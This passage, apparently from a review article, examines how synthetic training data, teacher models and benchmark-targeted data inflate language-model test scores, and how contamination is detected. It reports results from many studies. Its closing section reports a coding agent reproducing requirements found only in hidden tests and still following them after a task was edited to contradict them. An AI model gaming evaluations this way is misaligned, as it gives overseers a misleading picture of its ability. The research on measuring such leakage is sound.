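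Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. Suppose that the teacher and student begin as copies of the same base model, and that training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

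δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which cannot be negative because it is a squared length multiplied by a positive number. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If δ was itself one small step to reduce the error on a set of test questions, the student's step also reduces that error, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

The argument holds only for small changes, and it fails if the student has a different base model, because its parameters then don't correspond to the teacher's. Experiments mostly show that the effect depends on a shared base model too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student with the same base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers,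 up from none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to parts of the signal that are specific to one model's internals.

A student can acquire a teacher's preference even when they don't share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments with small models and counted the students that acquired a preference more strongly than every control student. When students learned from number sequences, 97% of those that shared the teacher's base model met this criterion, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the base models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But when the students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for it, sharing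 a base model gave no consistent advantage.

Experiments on abilities are more relevant to test scores than experiments on preferences, because a preference for cats is simpler than a memorised set of answers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed any example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, while a student of an untrained teacher scored 26.6%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

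Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on an ability that the student did not already have. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random parameters, an arbitrary rule that no model could know in advance. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the rule, while those trained on its sampled text learned to answer with the required four numbers but predicted no better than always giving the average. Memorised answers to test questions are more like this arbitrary rule than like letter counting, which suggests that they would not pass easily through sampled text.

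The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all of the student's parameters. Even with LoRA, it largely disappeared if the prompt at the start of the test differed from the one used in training. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model when they trained all its parameters. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues also trained all the parameters, so their large ARC gains for Qwen3-0.6B are further evidence that full training doesn't always remove the effect. Their three-question advantage on GPQA is too small to be evidence either way.

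### Teachers contaminated by accident

In ordinary pipelines, the teacher has usually trained on some test items by accident, among trillions of tokens of other text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that the benefit of this exposure fades as a model trains on more data. With enough training, even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question no longer made a significant difference. The benefit has less time to fade when items enter near the end of training, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did for Olmo 3.

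In ordinary distillation, too, a student inherits little of what its teacher has memorised. For *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues trained a large teacher on a million web passages and a smaller student on the same passages, with the teacher's probabilities as its targets. They counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue it word for word for 50 tokens. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size, trained without a teacher, had not. The student inherited 18 of them. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test does not require word-for-word recall, so this result does not rule out a small gain in the student's test scores.

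Training on text sampled from the teacher passed on 2.7 times as many of these passages as training on its probabilities. Sampled text can contain the memorised passage itself, as when a teacher reproduces test items, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict those for the random rule.

For most pipelines, the hidden route is therefore probably a minor source of inflation. Qwen3-0.6B scored only 1 to 5 points higher on GPQA with a deliberately contaminated teacher than with a clean one, and a teacher with a few accidental test items should have a smaller effect. The risk is greatest when a company distils one of its own models into another with the same base and uses the teacher's full probabilities. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of an accidentally contaminated teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues note that the larger and more varied datasets used in production could strengthen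 transfer.

If inflation does arise this way, searching the student's training data will not reveal it. Decontamination filters look for text that resembles test items in wording or meaning, and a list of numbers resembles them in neither. The signal can also be spread across many examples. The answers to 198 four-option questions contain at most 396 bits, which is about an eighth of a bit per example if the training data has 3,000 number sequences. Any one sequence could have come from a clean teacher, so an auditor would have to examine the teacher or compare its student with a clean teacher's student.

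## Training data and tests built from the same pattern

In distribution leakage, the training data share a pattern with the test, such as its question style or the list of words its scoring program counts. A benchmark score can then overstate a model's ability even if no test item reached the synthetic data, the generator or the teacher. A search for copied items can't detect this leakage, and researchers disagree about whether its most common form is a fault.

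### Data made to resemble a benchmark

A developer who wants a higher score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, can ask a language model to write thousands of similar problems. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas et al., ICML 2026) compares training on such benchmark-targeted data with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes.

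They measured the effect with an Inflation Score, which requires a held-out set of questions that tests the same capability as the benchmark. Let B be a model's accuracy on the benchmark and H its accuracy on the held-out questions. The subscript 1 stands for training with the synthetic data and 0 for training without them. Then

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀).

Suppose the data raise benchmark accuracy from 50% to 70% and held-out accuracy from 48% to 58%. The gap grows from 2 points to 12, so the Inflation Score is 10 points, half of the apparent 20-point gain on the benchmark. Subtracting the original gap corrects for held-out questions that were slightly harder to begin with.

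The result depends heavily on which held-out questions are chosen. If they share the benchmark's format and topics, the synthetic data will improve scores on them almost as much as on the benchmark, and the Inflation Score will be close to zero. If they also require a skill that the benchmark doesn't, gains from useful practice will look like inflation.

Thankaraj and colleagues found in one experiment that benchmark-targeted data can inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of half a benchmark can raise scores on the other half. Both effects depend on the amount of data, so a few hundred lookalike problems are not necessarily as harmful as the test itself.

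Thankaraj and colleagues also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting of the problem. Models trained on benchmark-targeted data did substantially worse on it, although the reasoning was the same. The researchers see this as a sign of shortcuts specific to the benchmark. An unfamiliar setting might make a problem harder for any model, so the evidence for shortcuts is how much further these models' scores fall than those of models that never trained on such data.

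Comparing gradients exposed this specialisation better than comparing embeddings did, though imperfectly. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. If a synthetic problem and a benchmark question have similar gradients, training on either changes the model in much the same way, even when the texts look different. An audit of 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found patterns like those in the controlled experiments, but it could not establish which training data caused them because it examined only finished models.

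Similar-looking text does not always explain a gain. In an experiment reported in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), researchers split one synthetic dataset by how close each text's embedding came to any GSM8K question, then trained separate models on the closer and the more distant texts. The GSM8K gains were nearly identical. Perhaps the data taught the models something general. But the split relied on embeddings, which Thankaraj and colleagues found to be the weaker detector, so it may have missed the resemblance that mattered.

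Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use their title, *Benchmark Shadows*, to mean gains on targeted tests without a proportional improvement elsewhere. They looked for traces of narrow training data in a model's parameters, which an auditor could examine without running any test. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch under several conditions. In one run, the first half of training used a tenth of the usual data, repeated ten times. In another, a language model had rewritten the data for the first half in simpler words and converted all programs to JavaScript. Both runs used ordinary data in the second half.

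The study's main summary measure was the share of weight matrices (the tables that hold the parameters) whose statistics fell in a range associated with good training. The final share was 78.6% with ordinary data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with simplified data. These percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, which would mean that only three fewer fell in the range with simplified data than with ordinary data. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training adjustments shrink, made a difference of 39 matrices. Some individual layers differed more clearly between datasets.

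Neither run used data that imitated a benchmark, and the language model that did the rewriting had instructions to leave exercises unchanged. Zou and colleagues also do not report benchmark scores for these runs. Their evidence on scores comes from existing models, such as AndesVL-4B, which slightly outscored Qwen3-VL-4B on reading documents (96.0 against 95.3) but scored far lower on a visual mathematics test (27.1 against 51.6). They acknowledge that such comparisons are correlational. The benchmark shadow is a useful idea, but Thankaraj and colleagues' controlled comparison is much better evidence that benchmark-targeted data produce one.

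### Choosing recipes by benchmark score

Even if developers don't imitate a benchmark, they can fit their synthetic data to it by trying many recipes and keeping the one with the best score.

Suppose a team compares 20 recipes on the 164 questions of HumanEval, and each recipe produces a model that would solve 70% of all questions of that kind. The standard error of each score, which measures its typical chance error, is

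√(0.7 × 0.3 / 164) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning recipe would therefore score about 76.7%, which is 6.7 points too high, although it is no better than the others.

In practice the models' errors are correlated, because all the models answer the same questions. If the correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the overshoot is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It would be about 4.7 points for ρ = 0.5 and 3.0 points for ρ = 0.8.

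Selection also favours recipes that suit the benchmark's format, an advantage that, unlike luck, would persist on new questions of the same kind.

Contamination can lead developers to choose a worse model, as well as inflate its score. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's language models, points out that the same benchmarks are used to monitor training and to choose which version to keep. A training recipe that contains reworded test questions may outscore a better recipe without them, and the developer then releases the weaker model.

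*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured the effect of openly selecting data to suit a benchmark. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), compares the embeddings of benchmark questions with those of 10 million web documents and ranks each document by its closeness to its nearest benchmark question. A simple classifier then learns to recognise highly ranked documents and selects the top-scoring tenth of a much larger collection.

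The researchers used this method to target either 10 common benchmarks or 39 others, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives average scores. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter for web text.

| Basis for selecting text | 10 common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the 10 common benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
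| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the 10 common benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1, compared with the existing filter. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The existing filter was not neutral either, because its makers had picked its training examples by testing candidates against benchmarks.

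Targeting a single test narrowed the model's abilities much further. In shorter training runs, a model trained on data targeting HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. When the data targeted MMLU instead, the model scored 53.0% on MMLU.

Selecting text by its similarity to the benchmarks' training questions gave an average of 62.3, and using the test questions instead gave 62.4. The gains therefore did not come from test items, which makes this a fairly pure case of distribution leakage.

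It may also understate what synthetic data could do. Even highly ranked web documents were only moderately similar to their closest benchmark question, whereas a generator can write as close a match as its user wants. The trade-off also appeared in a second collection of text. Language models had rephrased about 30% of that collection, but not to match these benchmarks.

This result seems to conflict with *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), which found that models did not generally do better on benchmarks that resembled their pretraining data more closely, except in multilingual tests. But that paper compared different benchmarks, which also vary in difficulty, and a hard benchmark can stay hard even if the training data contain a lot of similar text. The BETR experiments changed the data and kept the benchmarks the same, so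 they are better evidence about the effect of targeting.

### Tests that share a pipeline with the training data

Sometimes the training data resemble the test because both come from the same source. In Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, the shared source was a list of Korean dialect words. Recordings of Korean dialects exist, but their licence forbids redistribution. Han therefore used rules to turn standard Korean sentences into synthetic dialect, and measured how much of the benefit of real data they provided:

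recovery = (synthetic − base) / (real − base).

The three terms are the scores of a model trained on synthetic dialect, the same model before training, and the same model trained on real dialect. A recovery of 100% means the synthetic data helped as much as the real data.

Recovery was 92.3% on a metric that counted the regional word forms in a model's output, and 119.3% on one that checked whether those forms belonged to the requested region. The second score would mean that the synthetic dialect was better than the real one. But when Han compared the output with sentences from real speakers, recovery was 72.4%.

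The two word-based metrics gave inflated scores because the rules could produce every form on the scoring list. For the Jeju dialect, for example, the rules could insert all 12,790 forms on the list. The scores were inflated even though the synthetic data met the condition for clean synthetic data, I(S; T | D) = 0. The rules' word list came only from the training part of the data, so the synthetic data contained no leaked test sentences.

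Han then withheld a fifth of the forms from the rules and scored the models only on those forms. The table compares recovery with and without access to the withheld forms, for training sets of equal size.

| Measure | Rules had the scored forms | Forms withheld from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regional forms in the output | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Match with the requested region | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
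| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to real dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Only the two measures that used the word list fell. The 8.1% underestimates how well the model learned dialect, because it gives no credit for the other four-fifths of the forms. The last three rows are more credible, though comparison with a single real sentence penalises legitimate variation and Han used no human judges. Each column also comes from a single training run, and about a third of the source sentences differed between the two runs.

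Another experiment kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring list. Han defined metric-construction coverage as the share of scored forms that the rules can produce. As coverage rose from 0 to 1, median recovery rose from −54.8% to 84.8%. A negative value means the model used fewer of the listed forms than it had before training. The values at low coverage are unstable because the recovery formula divides by the lead of the model trained on real data, which was small there.

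A language model's style can connect training data to a test in the same way as a word list. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark that tests whether a search model can find a reworded version of a mathematics problem. Google's Gemini wrote the reworded versions. The researchers trained the same search model on two files of equal size. A language model other than Gemini wrote the examples in one file, using the benchmark's published prompt. A computer-algebra program produced the other file by making small changes to problems and proving that they stayed equivalent.

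On the easiest part of the benchmark, the model trained with the benchmark's prompt ranked the right document first for 62.4% of problems, compared with 17.1% for the other model. About a third of the rows in both files came from problems in the benchmark, but this item leakage explained only about one point of the 45-point gap.

Habibullah and colleagues also tried rewordings that a language model had written from unrelated prompts. These recovered 22 to 30 of the 45 points, so half to two-thirds of the advantage came from training on language-model rewording in general. The other 15 to 25 points required the benchmark's own prompt. Rewordings made by machine translation into another language and back recovered less than 2 points.

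The researchers then used olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages, so no language model had written either version. The gap shrank from 45 points to 10. The model trained with the benchmark's prompt found 66.3% of these matches, compared with 84.7% for the original model before either kind of training. Training only on English may have weakened its handling of other languages, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because the trained model also did worse than the original on problems reprinted in the same language (46.3% against 62.4%).

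### Judges related to the generator

Many tests of open-ended answers use a language model as the judge. If the judge is related to the model that generated the training data, it may favour the style that the student model learned from that data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting inflation of the student's scores "preference leakage" in their paper *Preference Leakage*.

In *Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-Judge*, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate student model was trained on each set of answers. The students were then compared in pairs, with their teachers as judges. The paper's preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is. If each teacher prefers its own student in 60%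 of comparisons, each student wins 60% with one judge and 40% with the other, an average of 50%. The score is then 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage exists in most model pairs, but every large score comes from a pair that includes Gemini. Because the two student models are compared directly with each other, bias in one judge is enough to produce a high score. The results are consistent with a bias in Gemini alone, or with a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share but Gemini lacks.

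The tests of relatedness are more convincing evidence that the link to the teacher matters. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series. The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices.

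The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinctive styles. In a separate run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

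### The dispute over practising the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, including adding question-and-answer data and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores. They say this is not malpractice. Ordinary supervised learning trains a model on some examples of a task and tests it on others, and it is accepted practice to train a tumour classifier on scans of tumours. A company whose customers want help with short Python functions has good reason to train its model to write them.

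People usually take a language model's success on grade-school problems as a sign that it can reason, including about problems its developer did not prepare it for. Once the developer has trained it on thousands of similar problems, the score no longer supports that conclusion. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, which has repeatedly turned out not to be the capability the benchmark is named after.

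The score is still valid evidence of performance on new questions of the same kind, so training on the test task is not cheating in the way that training on test items is. But a developer who claims a more general ability needs evidence that the gain transfers. Factory-GSM tests for this, as does MaxxBench, which slightly changes familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models scored lower on MaxxBench.

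Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much this practice can distort comparisons. They tested 56 base models, before any post-training. Models from after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to about half a point.

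Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. The researchers also tested models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage on these tests. When the same questions were presented as MMLU-style multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, their lead almost vanished when models no longer had to choose from a list. Memorised test items would not explain why the advantage depended on the format.

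Their remedy is to train every model on the same task data before comparing scores. They liken it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The remedy avoids having to find out what each model trained on, which is difficult. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the remedy does not simply make all models equal.

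However, the remedy shows which model is the better starting point for further training, while many leaderboard readers want to know which one works better as released. It also requires suitable task data and the ability to fine-tune every model, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

Giving the models equal practice also cannot show what they learned from it. The 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models either GSM8K's style or mathematics itself, and either would close the 19-point gap. Changing the answer format settled this question for MMLU, but GSM8K has no answer options to remove. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test the fine-tuned models on problems that require the same mathematics in a different form.

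## Detecting leakage from data, models and scores

A developer can search a model's training data for test items. An outside auditor may have only the finished model, and someone reading a paper has only its published scores. Each level of access allows different checks, and less access makes it harder to tell what leaked and how.

### Searching the training data

The usual method is n-gram matching, which is fast and finds exact copies. It looks for runs of n consecutive words that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. A program lists every 13-word run in a test question, looks each one up in the training data and flags any text that contains a match.

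Light rewording is enough to defeat a search for shared 13-word runs, as Yang and colleagues showed with a GSM8K question that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Janet eats three of the eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to work out how much she makes a day. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet has three "for her morning meal". The original has 52 words and therefore 40 runs of 13 words, none of which appears in the reworded version. The longest shared runs, such as "muffins for her friends", are four words long. Both versions require the same calculation, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18.

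Matching shorter runs of words would catch more rewordings, but it would also flag unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different algebra questions whose answer options are the same four combinations of "True" and "False". The options and their option letters alone make a shared run of 12 words.

Embedding search flags pairs of texts whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold. It can catch rewordings, but the threshold is hard to choose because questions on the same subject have similar embeddings even when their answers differ. It also misses translated questions unless the embedding model was trained on several languages.

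Yang and colleagues' own method, the LLM decontaminator, uses embeddings only to retrieve the k training texts most similar to each test item, where the auditor chooses k. A strong language model such as GPT-4 then judges whether each text is a rewording of the test item. With k = 10, a benchmark of 164 questions needs 1,640 judgements, however large the training data. The researchers found that two collections of pretraining data, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, overlapped with 8% to 18% of HumanEval.

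The method misses any duplicate that the embedding search ranks below the top k, and its results depend on what the judge counts as the same problem. Still, this general design found the duplicates in Olmo 3's data that standard filters almost entirely missed.

A generator can also write problems of the same type as a test item without rewording it. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tried to detect these too by combining checks at four levels:

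- **Tokens.** Min-K% takes the tokens of a test item that the trained model finds least likely, here the bottom 20%, and averages their log-probabilities. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text.
- **Meaning.** A synthetic example is suspicious if its embedding is close to a test item's, belongs to a cluster near the benchmark, and that cluster is unusually tight.
- **Reasoning.** The method compares the steps of worked solutions.
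- **Accuracy.** The method compares the model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on five rewordings of each.

Mehta tested this on 450 items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, with four kinds of planted contamination. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Exact copies | Rewordings | Same type of problem | Similar reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 13 words | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
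| Min-K% | 0.945 | 0.610 | 0.230 | 0.250 |
| Embedding search | 0.520 | 0.695 | 0.490 | – |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.550 | – |
| Four levels combined | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.650 |

The paper's headline improvement of 26.5% is the combined method's 26.5-point lead over embedding search on problems of the same type. Its lead over the LLM decontaminator, which did better than embedding search, is 20.5 points.

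Three researchers decided which examples counted as contaminated. This decision is straightforward for copies but not for problems of the same type, which are closer to distribution leakage than to contamination. The 0.755 therefore measures agreement with the researchers' judgement of how much similarity counts as contamination. Mehta also planted all the contamination, and acknowledges that contamination in real training data may differ.

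An auditor with both the data and the model can also compare gradients, which exposed benchmark-targeted data better than embeddings did. Influence functions can estimate how much each training example affected the answer to a test item, but Yang and colleagues consider the amount of computation required impractical.

### Testing whether a model has seen a dataset

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. These tend to be higher for text the model was trained on, but the difference is small, and predictable text gets high probabilities even if the model wasn't trained on it.

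Many commercial services return text without probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared detection methods designed for this black-box access. All had an AUC of about 0.5 across several language models, which is no better than guessing.

Other tests add up weak signals from many items to decide whether a model trained on a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) evaluated three of these tests on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. The tests were correct in 201 of the 335 cases (60%) where the researchers knew the right answer. The table breaks this down by test and data. The Pile is a public collection of pretraining text.

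| Test | Parts of the Pile | Benchmarks, OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a reference set that the model has not seen. A classifier learns from half of the items how to combine several membership signals, and a statistical test on the other half checks whether the combined signal is stronger for the suspect items. The result is meaningful only if the two sets are otherwise alike, as they were for the texts from the Pile, where the test did well.

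This is less likely to be true of a benchmark, whose official training and test parts can differ in difficulty or style. The test indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training parts of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the model had trained only on GSM8K's. The test was right in 12 of these 18 cases, while answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 15.

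Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own synthetic reference set. A language model trained on part of the suspect dataset generates new endings for the remaining texts. One classifier distinguishes the real endings from the synthetic ones using only their text, and a second also uses the audited model's membership signals. If the second does better, the audited model was probably trained on the real endings.

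This approach failed with 2,000 texts, roughly the size of a benchmark. The synthetic endings were so unconvincing that the text-only classifier could tell them from real ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the membership signals added little. When Zarzecki and colleagues used generators trained on nearly all of the data, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.51 to 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The 13 correct results out of 15 on OLMo 2 are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the test rarely flagged anything and the right answer was "not trained" in 12 of those cases.

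CoDeC measures how confidently a model predicts a text on its own and then after another example from the same dataset. Confidence usually rises if the dataset is unfamiliar, because the example gives clues about its format and vocabulary. CoDeC counts a dataset as seen if confidence falls for more than 80% of the texts, and as unseen if it falls for fewer than 60%. It flagged both the training and test parts of every Pile dataset. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a type of text, as in distribution leakage, more than exposure to particular items.

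Even a well-designed test can find nothing because it had too few items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out roughly how many an audit needs. Let α be the share of the benchmark that the model saw in training. Let e be the difference between the average membership scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of items is about

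m = (2.49 / αe)².

If e is 0.5 and a tenth of the benchmark leaked, the audit needs about 2,500 items. HumanEval has 164, so at the same e, about 39% of its questions would have to leak for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak.

These figures are only a guide. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan audits, it gave the wrong number of items in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test gave more conservative plans.

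One of their checks would be useful in any study of membership inference. A classifier with access to the texts but not the model should not be able to tell seen texts from unseen ones. If it can, the membership test may be picking up the same differences between the texts. Six of the researchers' own settings failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections.

Shihab and colleagues also added four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, to the training data of a small model. Exact copies were the easiest to detect, followed by rewordings and then copies with the words reordered. A generator that rewords test questions therefore makes leakage harder to find in the model as well as in the data.

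### Models that write out the test

Some models provide much more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran a continuation probe on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. In an ordinary evaluation, a base model receives several solved examples and a test question, and the software stops it after it answers. The probe removes the stopping rules, so the model continues in the same format, often writing more questions and answers. A program then compares these with the rest of the test set, excluding everything in the prompt.

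Under the matching rule, a test item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, all the options or background text, and the reference answer together. For HumanEval, the answer must be the benchmark's own reference program, not just any program that works. The rule ignores differences in capitalization and spacing but does not accept rewordings.

After answering one OpenBookQA question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more questions in test-set order, and 14 of them matched the originals completely. ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base both reproduced a HumanEval problem that contains the misspelling "examble". The table gives the percentage of test items that leaked on seven of the 20 benchmarks. On the other 13, no model's rate reached 10%.

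| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of leakage. The benchmark's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often write the other without having trained on it.

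Most of the probe's errors are missed leaks, so a rate of zero does not rule out leakage. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but different reference programs, which is why ERNIE's rate appears to fall from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+. If only the question had to match, its rate on HumanEval+ would be 98.8%. The length limit also varied, from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA, so rates on different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

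The probe also can't show whether the test items reached the model through synthetic data. The preserved order and misspelling suggest that the training data contained copies of the benchmark files. A web crawl could have collected them, someone could have added them deliberately, or a generator could have copied them into a synthetic dataset. The model's output would look the same in each case. If the training data contained only rewordings, the model would be more likely to write rewordings, which the matching rule would not count.

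### A lower bound on ability

The researchers calculated an Anti-Hack score to measure how much the leaked items contributed to each model's score. It counts every leaked item as wrong but still includes it in the total. The table gives averages over all 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
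| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last shows that its lead depended on leaked items, but not that it is the weakest of the four models. The Anti-Hack score gives a model no credit for leaked items, though the model might have solved many of them without having seen them. In the extreme case of HumanEval, 158 of the 164 problems were leaked and ERNIE solved the other six, so its Anti-Hack score is 6/164, or 3.7%. Without the leak, it could have scored anywhere from 3.7% to 100%.

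The Anti-Hack score is therefore a lower bound on ability only if the probe found every leak that helped the model. The probe clearly missed some on HumanEval+, where ERNIE recited nearly all the questions but still has an Anti-Hack score of 78.7. If leaks were matched by question alone, that score would be 1.2 and ERNIE's overall average would be 60.9.

Accuracy on the items that did not leak is a better estimate of ability, provided that the leaked items were about as hard as the others. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked GPQA questions correctly and 50% of the rest. Its overall score was 59%, compared with 51% for both DeepSeek and MiMo, so its lead seems to come from the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems that did not leak, close to the overall scores of Hy3 (85%) and DeepSeek (84%). On these two benchmarks, ERNIE looks about as good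 as its competitors.

### Rules from hidden tests

A coding agent's score often depends on tests that it can't see while working. If the agent states a requirement that appears only in those tests, it may have learned the requirement in training. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did this in 23.3% of its attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these requirements, K3.1 Pro still followed the original requirement.

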